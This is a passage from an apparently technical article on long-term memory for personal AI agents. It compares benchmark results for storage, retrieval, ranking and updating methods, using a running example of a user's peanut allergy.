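Eight updates are also few for a personal agent. At 5,000 tokens per chunk, a year of Ruth's conversations would need about 220 updates. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of preserving the exception for almonds, the exception would have an 11% chance of lasting the year. The researchers did not measure this kind of loss, and a trained model may do much better than 99%. But the model sees only the previous profile and the new chunk, so it cannot restore a lost detail unless Ruth mentions it again.

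### Original text or fixed fields

Two companies have published opposite solutions to the problem of lost detail. MemVerge keeps the original text and uses language models sparingly. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemMachine* that extracting facts from every message is expensive, because it takes many model calls, and that errors accumulate. Their program splits each message into sentences and computes an embedding for each sentence. When a sentence matches a request, the program retrieves the whole message, the one before it and the two after it. If "I'm allergic" matched, the model would also see the agent's suggestion of Lotus.

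MemMachine scored 91.7% on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini and up to 93.0% on LongMemEval with GPT-5-mini. In a LoCoMo comparison with the same model, it used 4.2 million input tokens and Mem0 used 19.2 million. Wang and colleagues conclude that how a system recalls data matters more than how it stores them, as long as it keeps the original text. Retrieving 30 messages instead of 20 raised accuracy by 4.2 points in one comparison, while splitting messages into sentences added 0.8. But sentence splitting was the only storage change in that series of tests. They did not test replacing the original text with extracted facts while keeping everything else the same, so their conclusion goes further than their evidence.

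Meng and colleagues give examples of details that condensed records can lose. When asked what a woman's children liked, a system that relied on broad activity summaries answered camping, painting, the beach, hiking and pottery. The correct answer was dinosaurs and nature. When asked what kind of art another speaker made, it answered painting and drawing instead of abstract art. The researchers chose these cases to show the strengths of their own system, but the Ruth summary in the table would cause the same kind of mistake.

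The company xmemory argues for fixed fields in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (Petrov, Gusak and colleagues, 2026). In this approach, a schema defines in advance which kinds of record the store contains, which fields each has and which values are valid. An allergy record for Ruth might have fields for the person, the substance, the severity and safe alternatives. Ruth never said how severe her reaction is, so the program would store "unknown" rather than let a model guess. The agent could then look up the allergy directly instead of relying on a search about dinner to find it. Fixed fields also suit questions that similarity search handles poorly, such as how many trips Ruth took by train this year or which bookings she has not yet paid for.

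The hard part is filling the fields correctly. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each field right when all earlier fields are right, the chance of getting a whole 20-field record right is 0.97^20, or about 54%. xmemory therefore splits the work into steps. A model first decides whether the text contains a record of a given kind, then which fields apply, and then what their values are. The program checks the results and repeats only the parts that fail. With two attempts per field, the calculated chance rises to (1 − 0.03²)^20, or about 98%.

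That calculation assumes that the program detects every error and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A check can easily reject the word "peanut" in a date field, but detecting that a model has entered Nora's diet under Ruth's name is much harder. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that some errors of meaning go undetected. In their test on insurance claims, 62.7% of the outputs were correct in every field, compared with 61.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which filled in all the fields at once. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

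The results for the complete memory system, xmemory, are stronger. Petrov and colleagues tested it on changing records about employees, students, patients and bank clients. Its F1 score was 97.1%, against 80.2% to 87.2% for four other companies' products. F1 combines the share of returned facts that are correct with the share of correct facts that the system returned. On a second task, tracking shared lunch bills, xmemory scored 95.2%, the best of the other memory products scored 73.8%, and consumer AI applications from the major model companies reached about 92%.

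Both tests consist of orderly facts that fit predefined fields, and the paper does not claim that the results extend to open-ended conversation. MemMachine's results come from conversational tests, so neither company has shown that its approach does better on the other's kind of test. Someone also has to anticipate the right fields when designing a schema. If the allergy record had no field for safe alternatives, the agent would have no place in it to store Ruth's remark about almonds.

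Because the two approaches have different strengths, a designer could combine them. Fixed fields suit the few facts that the agent must never miss, such as allergies, while the agent can use the original text to answer questions that nobody foresaw. EnSIMem and ContextFact already link structured records to the source dialogue, and MemMachine keeps a profile of preferences alongside its messages. But keeping the original text also means keeping Ruth's diagnosis, unless the designer stores only the material related to preferences and loses the rest.

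### When to write

A system can write records during a conversation or after it ends. Mem0 processes each new exchange as it arrives, so a fact can become available within the same conversation. But the model extracts facts without the messages that come later. If Ruth moves the dinner to Friday two messages later, the system has to find and correct a record it just wrote. ContextFact processes the complete session at once, so it would have both days before writing anything. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an assistant could update its profile while the user is away, so the user doesn't have to wait.

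Information written to memory late may not be available when the agent needs it. Petrov and colleagues found that several memory products continued to process new information after reporting that they had accepted it. In some runs, the information took minutes to become reliably available. If Ruth mentions her allergy and immediately opens a new chat to order dinner, the agent may search a store that does not yet include the allergy. MemMachine reduces this risk by keeping the most recent messages available without a search.

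Whether careful writing is worthwhile depends, again, on how often the memory is read later. Petrov and colleagues assume that writing to a store with fixed fields takes 10 units and each read takes 1, against 3 and 6 for a store of text. With ten reads per write, the totals are 20 and 63 units. Under these assumptions, fixed fields use fewer units in total from the second read. The figures are estimates rather than measured token counts. Many things that Ruth says will never be read again, and for those the best method is the one that takes the fewest units to write.

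### How a wrong guess becomes a stored fact

Unlike a reading error, which spoils one answer, a writing error can affect every later answer that uses the record. Suppose the extracting model confuses two sisters and writes "Ruth is vegetarian" when the vegetarian is Nora. The agent suggests vegetarian restaurants, and Ruth, who doesn't mind, books one. The next time the model updates her profile, it treats the booking as confirmation. After a few more dinners the preference looks well supported, even though most of the evidence came from the agent's own suggestions.

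Models often confuse the user's preferences with someone else's. Jiang and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on full conversation histories and found that they identified users' own preferences correctly 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's. The models also relied on stereotypes, correctly identifying 48.9% of preferences that fitted the stereotype of the user's background and 33.0% of those that went against it. A model that made the same errors when writing memories would store guesses based on the user's background as facts about the user.

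Once the guess is stored, the answering model has little evidence that it might be wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined four cases in which an agent in regular use had invented information. In all four, the surrounding software gave the model faulty text, including summaries from earlier days with no indication of their source, and the model built a fluent answer on it. The study recommends labelling stored text by the credibility of its source. Tests that score only final answers can miss where such an error began, so *HaluMem* (2025) scores extraction, updating and answering separately. Each of its two datasets contains about 15,000 memories.

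A system can also check entries before it saves them. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) matches each extracted entry to the most relevant turn of the conversation and uses a model to judge whether the entry follows from that turn. If not, the system splits the entry into single claims and checks each one. A language model corrects or discards claims that fail. For example, "Ruth is vegetarian" should fail if the turn describes Nora, not Ruth, as the vegetarian.

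The same check would probably reject "Ruth prefers trains", because the evidence is spread over four bookings and no single message supports it. The airport strike could also explain those bookings equally well. A more accurate record would list the four bookings, mark the preference as inferred and link to the conversations. The agent could then list trains first when it offers options, but ask Ruth before buying a non-refundable ticket.

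## Finding the right memory for a request

Ruth and her agent exchange about 22,000 messages a year, assuming 50 tokens a message. When she asks for a restaurant, a program has to choose the few records that the model will read. It can count the words each record shares with her request, which takes less than a millisecond, or let a model run one search after another, which takes seconds. The slower methods help with some requests, but even they can miss an allergy when the request contains no hint of it.

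### Matching words and meanings

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores each record by the words it shares with the request. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long records lose points because they match more words by chance. Rare words count for more than common ones. In a common version of the formula, the weight of a word is

ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1)

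where N is the number of records and n is the number that contain the word. If 3 of Ruth's 22,000 messages contain "Lotus" and 500 contain "dinner", the weights are 8.7 and 3.8.

BM25 cannot match "somewhere to eat" with "restaurant", but embedding search often can. It ranks records by the cosine similarity between the request's embedding q and each record's embedding m:

cos(q, m) = Σ qᵢmᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σmᵢ²)

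Which method finds more depends on how people word their requests. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on five sets of questions, most of them about Wikipedia passages. On average, the top five results contained 55.1% of the needed passages with BM25 and 73.4% with NV-Embed-v2, a large embedding model. But in a test by Shu and colleagues that replaced names with codes such as E57, a model answered 80.8% of questions correctly with BM25 and 68.9% with NV-Embed-v2. BM25 can match a code exactly, but a code has little meaning for an embedding to capture. The same should apply to Ruth's booking references.

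Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, tested searches with unfinished messages such as "the standup with Alex is at". A search succeeded if it returned the current time of that meeting, without an outdated time or one for a different Alex. BM25 succeeded in 87.3% of cases and a small embedding model in 83.6%. Both found the right fact every time, but the embedding model more often also returned one about another person with the same first name. Adding the name of the person the user was writing to raised BM25's success rate from 77.4% to 87.3%.

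Searching by embedding normally means comparing the request with every record. Approximate nearest-neighbour search saves time by checking only some of them, at the risk of missing a close match. Some programs link each record to similar ones and follow the links to records closer to the request. Others sort similar embeddings into groups and search only the groups nearest the request. *Cognis* (2026) uses embeddings whose first 256 numbers work as a rougher embedding on their own. It shortlists 200 records using these numbers, then ranks them using all 768. This reduced the median search time from 32 to 18 milliseconds, with little effect on accuracy.

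Searching one person's records rarely requires such shortcuts. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), scoring all 11,999 records in a store, each with an embedding of 63 numbers, took 0.20 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion to both the number of records and the length of the embeddings, scoring Ruth's 22,000 messages with embeddings of 1,000 numbers would take about 6 milliseconds.

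A program can also combine word matching with embeddings. BM25 scores and cosines have different scales, so a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each record's position in the two rankings:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A record that ranks 5th by both words and meaning scores 0.031, so it ranks above one that is 1st by words and 40th by meaning, which scores 0.026. Fusion protects against the worst failures of either method, but it doesn't always beat the better one. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, fusion succeeded in 84.3% of cases, a rate between those of embeddings alone and BM25 alone.

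### Reranking the best candidates

The program computes the embedding of Ruth's allergy record before she asks about dinner, so the embedding cannot reflect her request. A second model, called a reranker, processes the request together with a candidate record and scores how well they fit, so it might connect satay with peanuts. Doing this for 22,000 records would take too long, so the program first uses a faster search to select perhaps 20 to 100 candidates. If that search misses the allergy record, the reranker never processes it.

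Rerankers differ greatly in speed. *MemReranker* (2026) measured an average of about 0.25 seconds for small models built for the task and 1.5 seconds for GPT-4o-mini, a general language model. A selection method in *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) took a median of 6 milliseconds to choose 20 records from 100 candidates and 22 milliseconds to choose 20 from 500.

### Following links between facts

Sometimes no single record matches the request well, but a chain of records connects the request to the information needed to answer it. Suppose Ruth asks, "Is Lotus a good place for my birthday?" One record states that Lotus cooks in peanut oil, and another that Ruth is allergic to peanuts. The allergy record mentions neither Lotus nor birthdays, but it is linked to the request through the record about peanut oil.

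HippoRAG 2, by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, is designed to find such chains. When it stores text, it uses a language model to extract three-part facts, such as "Lotus, cooks in, peanut oil". It turns the first and last parts of each fact into points in a graph and links them. It also links phrases with very similar embeddings, such as "peanut oil" and "peanuts", and links every passage of the original text to the phrases in it.

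For each request, the program finds the five facts with the closest embeddings, and a language model discards irrelevant ones. The phrases in the remaining facts become starting points for an algorithm called Personalized PageRank. It works out where a walker would spend time if, at each step, the walker either followed a random link or jumped back to a starting point. In symbols,

p = (1 − d)s + dWp

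where p is the share of time spent at each point, s is the distribution of starting points, W contains the chances of moving from one point to another, and d is the chance of following a link instead of jumping back.

In a graph with only four points in a row (Lotus, peanut oil, peanuts and Ruth), a walker that starts equally often at Lotus and peanut oil, with d set to 0.5, spends 37% of its time at Lotus, 47% at peanut oil, 13% at peanuts and 3% at Ruth. The allergy gains some weight, although it was not in the request. A record about trains with no link to these points would gain none. In the full system, every passage is also a starting point, with a small weight that depends on its similarity to the request. If the language model discards all five facts, the program uses ordinary embedding search instead.

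HippoRAG 2's top five results contained 78.2% of the needed passages, compared with 73.4% for embedding search. The gain was largest on a set of questions that require connecting several passages, rising from 76.5% to 90.4%. On simple questions it was at most 2.6 points. In tests with parts of the system removed or replaced, matching the request to whole facts instead of to the names in it raised the average share of needed passages found from 74.6% to 87.1% on questions requiring several passages. Having a language model discard irrelevant facts added only 0.7 points, so a designer could leave out this extra model call and still find nearly as many of the needed passages.

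These tests used encyclopaedia articles and novels. On the conversations in LoCoMo, Shu and colleagues found that HippoRAG 2 had almost no advantage over embedding search, with a judging model accepting 74.0% and 73.0% of answers respectively. They attribute this to the lack of dates and events in HippoRAG 2's graph.

### Searching in several steps

If Ruth asks, "Where did I last eat with Nora before my trip to Lisbon?", one search is unlikely to be enough, because the program has to find the date of the trip first and then look for her last meal with Nora before it. REMem, the system of dated summaries and facts described earlier, lets a language model plan these steps. The model can search by words or by embedding, follow links from a summary or a person, and restrict results to a period. After each step it either searches again or answers. Shu and colleagues allowed up to three steps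 for questions about conversations and up to five for harder questions about time.

They compared this version with one that searches REMem's records only once:

| Test | Full context | Embedding search | REMem, one search | REMem, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 76.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| Complex-TR | 81.6% | 80.4% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| Test of Time | 79.7% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 93.1% |

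The last two tests cover the order and timing of events, and searching in several steps helped greatly there. On LoCoMo it made little difference, probably because only 14.2% of the questions need evidence from more than one session. It also used more input tokens there: REMem used about 9,000 per question with several steps and 900 with one search, compared with 26,000 for full context.

Further searching would not fix many of the remaining errors. Shu and colleagues examined 100 wrong LoCoMo answers from REMem. In 46, the model had found the right kind of information but chose the wrong detail. When asked for a man's favourite video game, for example, it named a different game he liked. In another 18, it answered that no information was available even though the search had returned the evidence.

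### How long each step takes

Published timings come from different machines and data, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Three more sets of timings fill gaps in the list. *SkillRet* (2026) timed embedding models of various sizes on a data-centre graphics processor. *Confidence Comes from Experience* used an online embedding service. *PreCoMem* (2026) timed the whole retrieval process in a memory system that uses GPT-4o-mini.

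| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | 0.1 ms | Deng and Sinchaisri |
| Computing the request's embedding on a data-centre processor | 7 to 61 ms | *SkillRet* |
| Computing it through an online service | 570 ms | *Confidence Comes from Experience* |
| Embedding search in two stages | 18 ms | *Cognis* |
| Reranking with a small model | about 250 ms | *MemReranker* |
| Reranking with GPT-4o-mini | 1,549 ms | *MemReranker* |
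| All retrieval steps in PreCoMem | 1,950 ms | *PreCoMem* |
| REMem with several steps, including the answer | 4,300 ms on LoCoMo, 12,600 ms on Complex-TR | Shu and colleagues |

Comparing embeddings takes so little time that a single request to an online service can take longer than the rest of the search. Calling a general language model causes the longest delays. Retrieval accounted for most of PreCoMem's median response time of 2.35 seconds.

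### Recency, importance and relevance

Similarity alone treats a remark from last year like one from this morning. The score in Park and colleagues' simulated town therefore adds recency and importance to relevance:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of hours since the program last retrieved the record. Importance is a language model's rating of the record from 1 to 10, made when the program stores it. Relevance is the record's cosine similarity to the current situation. The program rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies each measure by a weight (α), which Park and colleagues set to 1 for all three, and adds up the results. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems that use retrieval still follow this scheme.

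Suppose Ruth asks her agent to book a Thai dinner for six, and the agent's memory holds four records. The ratings and similarity scores in this example are invented.

| Record | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a Thai curry recipe | 1 day ago | 0.887 | 2 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Booked an Italian restaurant | 7 days ago | 0.431 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
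| Mentioned a diagnosis in a letter | 60 days ago | 0.0007 | 8 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Is allergic to peanuts | 90 days ago | 0.00002 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

After 90 days, or 2,160 hours, the allergy's recency is 0.995^2,160, or about 0.00002, which becomes 0 after rescaling. Its importance becomes (3 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.17 and its relevance (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.50, for a total of 0.67. With k set to 3, the model would receive the diagnosis, which has nothing to do with dinner, but not the allergy.

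The low importance rating is plausible because Park and colleagues' instructions define importance as how "poignant" a memory is, with brushing teeth as a 1 and a break-up as a 10, and a remark about peanut oil may not seem poignant. If the instructions used safety instead and the allergy received a 10, its score would rise to 1.50, putting it in third place, ahead of the diagnosis. Doubling the weight of importance as well would put it first. A more reliable fix is to keep the allergy in a short profile that the program includes with every request, so that it never has to be ranked against other records.

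The scoring rule also favors records that the program has retrieved recently. Each retrieval resets a record's recency to 1, while a record that the program doesn't retrieve loses half its recency every six days and becomes even less likely to come up. Mem0's *Memory decay for long running agents* describes a milder form, which multiplies a record's relevance by up to 1.5 if the program has used the record recently, so a recent record with no relevance still scores 0.

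Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, lowered the scores of some records that came up often, because these can crowd out others. Their program multiplies a record's score by

1 − λ × n / (n + κ)

where n counts how often the program has marked the record down, and λ and κ set the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 and κ at 10, ten marks reduce the score by a quarter. A trained model chose which retrieved records to mark. This improved answers in all 15 combinations of memory system and test, by 0.70 to 3.37 percentage points. A simpler version marked down every record each time it came up. It sometimes worked as well, but on a test of group conversations it reduced accuracy for three of the five systems. Ruth's allergy shows the danger. The program should retrieve it for every dinner, so the simple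 version would lower its score with each one.

### When the request does not resemble the record

The request "Book a Thai dinner" has little in common with the stored memory "Ruth is allergic to peanuts" except that Thai dishes often contain peanuts, which neither mentions. A language model can probably make this connection, but only if the search returns the allergy record.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests 125 cases in which a personal fact should affect a later request. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, which normally uses almond flour. In another, a cat owner asks about putting lilies on a table, and many lilies are toxic to cats. The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long chat history, with 38 more sessions after it. They then asked about the fact directly and, separately, made the request it should affect.

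When GPT-5-mini was given the relevant fact, it took it into account in 84.0% of the requests. When six memory systems had to retrieve the fact, the best succeeded in 14.4%, although some had recalled almost every fact when asked directly. A-Mem answered every direct question correctly with the larger of two embedding models, but found the needed fact for only 12.0% of the requests that didn't ask for it directly. So Ruth cannot check her agent by asking what she is allergic to, because it may answer correctly and still suggest a dish that contains the allergen, such as satay.

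Those figures describe hard cases rather than ordinary use. Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate cases because the request resembled the fact too closely. A typical dinner request may well mention food, which gives the search something to match. But the remaining cases include drug interactions and allergies, where a single failure can do serious harm.

A record that merely resembles the request can displace a less similar one that should decide the answer. *Towards Root Memory* (2026) tests searches with both kinds of record. If Ruth once praised a Thai restaurant, that remark could displace the record of her allergy. Preferences have the same problem. In an example from *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026), a request for a recommendation retrieves the user's general thoughts on creativity instead of the useful record, which concerns a new interest in recording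 nature sounds. The paper proposes ranking records by how much evidence they provide for the decision rather than by their resemblance to the request.

One remedy is to rewrite the request before searching. A language model could expand "Thai dinner for six" to include peanuts, shellfish, allergies and diets, which would match Ruth's record. However, it would have to add allergies without any information that she has one. Li and colleagues included a system that can plan its own searches in up to fifteen steps, and it still took the fact into account in at most 7.2% of requests. Rewriting also takes time. *GEM* (2026) shortened this step by writing at most 64 tokens before searching. It matched the retrieval quality of a longer rewriting method and was about twenty times faster, but it was still much slower than computing an embedding alone. Stored preferences can also be used to steer the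 search, as described in the section on phones and laptops.

A short profile works much better. When Li and colleagues kept one in the model's context, the share of requests handled correctly rose to 68.8%. That is still below 84.0%, because a profile helps only if it includes the relevant fact and later updates don't remove it. Systems that already combined a profile with retrieval did not achieve the same gain.

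Sending a 200-token profile with 50 requests a day adds 10,000 tokens, which cost two cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's normal input price. Caching can lower the cost further because the profile seldom changes. But the model receives the whole profile with every request, including requests to write to Ruth's employer, so the profile is a suitable place for the allergy but not the diagnosis.

Even when an agent can see a relevant fact, its answer may not change. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems with 1,000 preferences and found that many could state a preference but failed to act on it. The most common cause was failing to understand the preference, ahead of failing to retrieve it. However, the test made retrieval fairly easy, with one relevant passage per preference and few distracting ones.

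### How many records to retrieve

Planning dinner with Nora requires three records: Ruth's allergy, the exception for almonds and Nora's vegetarian diet. If the search returns only the allergy, it has found something useful, but the agent may still book a steakhouse. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMemState*, measure this with three quantities:

- **Hit rate** is the share of questions for which the search finds at least one needed record.
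- **Coverage** is the share of needed records that it finds, averaged over all questions.
- **Complete retrieval rate** is the share of questions for which it finds every needed record.

The search that found only the allergy would count as a hit, with coverage of one third, but not as complete retrieval.

EvoMemState finds the ten facts whose embeddings are most similar to the request's, then adds any facts linked to them as updates or contradictions. If Ruth moves a dinner from Saturday to Friday, a search that finds the old date will also return the new one. Its developers compared it with other systems on a revised version of the LoCoMo benchmark.

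| System | Hit rate | Coverage | Complete retrieval | Tokens retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoMemState | 81.6% | 74.7% | 68.0% | 565 |
| MemoryBank | 78.9% | 72.7% | 66.9% | 816 |
| A-MEM | 78.9% | 72.4% | 66.2% | 1,440 |
| Plain embedding search | 68.4% | 61.5% | 56.4% | 316 |
| MemGPT | 45.3% | 38.4% | 32.3% | 2,725 |
| Mem0 | 11.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 285 |

EvoMemState found slightly more evidence than MemoryBank with 31% fewer tokens. MemGPT retrieved the most text but found less evidence than plain search. Mem0's retrieval figures may be too low, because the measure may miss evidence that a system has reworded. With one of the answering models, Mem0 got 25.7% of the questions right, more than twice its hit rate. Every system's complete-retrieval rate was below its hit rate, so a designer who looks only at hits will overestimate how often the model has all the evidence it needs.

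Raising k has a cost beyond the extra tokens. Shu and colleagues tried embedding search on LoCoMo with the 3 and the 10 best-matching messages:

| Type of question | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| Of these, questions combining several facts | 51.4% | 64.9% |
| Questions the conversation does not answer | 73.1% | 61.2% |

The first row is calculated from their results by category. With ten messages, the model answered more questions correctly, especially those that required combining facts. But it also invented answers more often when it should have said it had no information. Extra messages seem to give the model more material that looks like an answer.

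Deng and Sinchaisri found the same danger with names. Their main system returned up to six facts, and 145 of its 1,200 results included a fact about the wrong person. In 94 of these, the correct fact ranked first and the wrong one came later. Returning only the top fact would have avoided those 94 errors, but it would have ruled out answers that need two facts.

A program can return every record above a minimum similarity instead of a fixed number of records, so that a request with no good match returns nothing. *PersistBench* (2026) tested several thresholds. Higher ones reduced the use of memories from unrelated parts of the user's life but also blocked useful memories more often. Deng and Sinchaisri tested a rule that returned nothing unless the best match stood out from the rest, but it failed to carry over from their own data to public conversations. A threshold that works for one store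 may therefore need adjusting for another.

The number of records retrieved, k, can affect response time more than the search method. On Deng and Sinchaisri's hardware, embedding search added about 18 milliseconds, but the model took far longer to process the retrieved facts. For Ruth, a sensible starting point would be a short profile containing the allergy and other facts that must never be missing, plus a few records retrieved for each request. The program could let the model search again when a question depends on several events.

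## Updating memories and letting them expire

Ruth's memory store has a record that she prefers trains to flights. On 20 October she tells her agent that she has been flying again since 1 September. If the program adds this to the store without changing the old record, the next search for her travel habits may return either record or both. A designer can choose among four procedures for handling the conflict.

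| Procedure | What the store holds afterwards | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | Only the new preference | Comparing each new fact with the existing ones | A wrong update destroys the right value |
| Mark as superseded | The new preference, linked to the old one | The same comparison, plus space for old records | The program doesn't notice that two records concern the same thing |
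| Period of validity | Both preferences, with start and end dates | Model calls to find dates and contradictions | A misread date or mistaken remark ends a true fact |
| Keep both | Both preferences, with no ruling between them | More text and more reasoning for each request | The model answers from the old record |

### Four ways to record a change

Overwriting a stored value keeps the store small and gives the model a single value to read, but it can't be undone. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000, and a user who says a week later that the increase was an error. In the paper's tests of such retractions, a store that kept replaced values restored the right one every time, while an overwriting store never did because it no longer had the earlier value.

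To mark a record as superseded, the program must detect that a new fact replaces it. Similarity scores are little help with this. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared 98 pairs of facts and found that contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.812 to the original, slightly above the 0.800 for restatements. A contradiction can change a single word, as in "Ruth prefers trains" and "Ruth prefers planes", while a paraphrase may change most of the words. Yadav's system, MemStrata, splits facts into subject, relation and object. If a new fact has the same subject and relation as an old one but a different object, the program marks the old one as superseded without calling a model.

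This rule depends on consistent field names. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, the extracting model created 346 fields where there should have been 239, because it gave some attributes more than one name. If it filed Ruth's old preference under "preferred transport" and the new one under "travel habits", both would remain current. Qin and Lu's program therefore searches for similar field names and uses a model to judge whether they mean the same thing. The rule also works only for relations that have one value at a time. If Ruth later mentions an allergy to penicillin, a program that allowed one value for "is allergic to" would retire the record of her peanut allergy.

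Zep, a commercial memory service, uses periods of validity. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four times stored with each fact: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system marked it invalid. Ruth's preference for trains would end on 1 September, but the system would mark it invalid on 20 October. The agent could then work out how she liked to travel in August and why it was still booking trains for her in early October. A language model compares each new fact with related ones, and if two contradict each other, the system sets the old fact's end date to the date the new one became true. It always gives priority to newer information, so a mistaken remark can cause it to mark a true fact invalid.

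Old versions can also confuse the model that reads them. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared two ways of presenting a changed fact. The model answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly when the current record mentioned the earlier value in a sentence, but only 72 when it received separate dated versions. For Ruth, the better record would be "Ruth is happy to fly; until September she preferred trains."

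If a system keeps both the old and the new record, the model has to decide which is current when it answers a question. In Yadav's tests on changing software facts, such as renamed functions, a model that had to answer from both versions gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% with MemStrata. But the model was small and received no dates, which made the test harder. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* that adding the current date and each memory's date raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

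Accuracy also depends on how the model chooses between versions. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) used numbered facts in which the higher number was the newer version. A model got 67.2% right when it answered directly, 76.0% when it first listed the matching facts and then picked the newest, and 78.0% when ordinary code picked the newest from the list. Most of the gain came with the separate listing step, although the direct answers also used a more random setting. *APEX-MEM* (2026) keeps everything and has an agent with several search tools resolve conflicts for each question. It scored 88.88% on LoCoMo and 86.2% on LongMemEval, so the approach can work well, but the agent has to repeat the work each time.

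Reconstructing a fact's current value from retrieved text takes more work the more often the fact has changed. When Qin and Lu tested facts that changed repeatedly, a system that had to do this fell to 25% accuracy, while one that determined the current value as each update arrived stayed at 100%.

### Real changes and false ones

All these procedures are easiest to apply when the newest statement is true. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this case and two others. In one, a later remark wrongly contradicts a stable fact, as when Ruth misstates her year of birth. In the other, two preferences are valid under different conditions, as when she flies for work but takes the train with Nora. The researchers simulated twelve users with about 52 sessions each and asked six memory systems questions about all three kinds of conflict.

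| System | True change | False contradiction | Depends on a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |

LangMem handled true changes best and conditions worst. A system that readily replaces old values may also discard the condition that made both values correct. Better storage would not fix every error. For true changes, LangMem's top three results included the right record 78.4% of the time, but it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

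Some conflicts can't be resolved from stored memories alone. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests whether a model notices and explains such a conflict and asks for the missing information. Asking is especially important in medicine. Breschi (2026) warns that replacing older facts with the user's latest statement can endanger patients, because what they report is current but prone to recall errors, while their medical records are validated but often out of date. Breschi's design stores the two separately and weighs the evidence when they disagree. If Ruth says she ate satay last night and felt fine, her agent should not mark her peanut allergy as outdated, because the satay may have been made without peanuts.

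### Checking for contradictions before saving

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) describes MOSAIC, a system that checks each new fact before saving it. MOSAIC finds the stored facts with the most similar embeddings, and a language model judges whether the new fact contradicts any of them. If it does, MOSAIC updates the old fact, rejects the new one or flags both for a person to review, depending on which has better evidence. Ideally, it would flag the satay remark for review.

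The researchers planted 50 errors in guidelines on high blood pressure, such as a wrong target pressure. MOSAIC detected 33 of them (66%), while the best of six other systems detected 7. However, MOSAIC ran on Qwen3.5-Plus and the others on GPT-4o, so the model may account for part of the difference. The score also leaves out correct facts that a system wrongly flags, which matter because a check that questioned everything Ruth said would soon annoy her.

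In about 60% of the missed errors, the search did not return the contradicted fact because its embedding was too far away. In most of the rest, both values were plausible. The check might miss the satay remark if its embedding was not close enough to that of the allergy record.

A system that detects a contradiction can still update the memory incorrectly. On the shorter version of HaluMem, a test that scores each stage of memory separately, MOSAIC made 55.8% of updates correctly, compared with 62.1% for MemOS. On the longer version, MOSAIC led by 83.3% to 65.3%. MOSAIC made more false updates than MemOS on both versions, with 2.9% against 0.4% on the shorter one and 3.9% against 0.3% on the longer one.

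### Merging duplicates

If Ruth mentions her allergy every time she plans a dinner, the store fills up with records of the same fact. They can take up all the top-k results, leaving no room for the record of Nora's diet. A program can merge them into one record, ideally with a count and the date of each mention. Zep checks for duplicates only among facts that connect the same two people or things, so it can't merge Ruth's opinion of Lotus with Nora's.

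Kerestecioglu and colleagues, all at Microsoft, tested merging on two kinds of data. The first was 120,000 events from the public issue tracker of VS Code, a programming tool. Merging duplicates and forgetting low-value events shrank the store by 58%. The program's score for keeping events that later activity referred to was 97.2%, up from 75.4% when it kept everything. The test didn't require the program to answer questions, and an issue tracker contains far more repetition than most people's conversations.

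The second test used LongMemEval, with about 50 sessions per question. Plain retrieval from the full history scored 78.4% and retrieval after removing duplicates scored 76.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With duplicates removed, correct answers to questions about preferences rose from 17 to 21 out of 30, but that is too few questions to prove a benefit. When the program grouped related messages and merged each group into a summary, accuracy fell to 48.4%. Yadav also found that merging lowered accuracy. An early version of MemStrata that merged similar facts scored 62% on questions about unchanging project facts, compared with 82% for the version that kept them separate.

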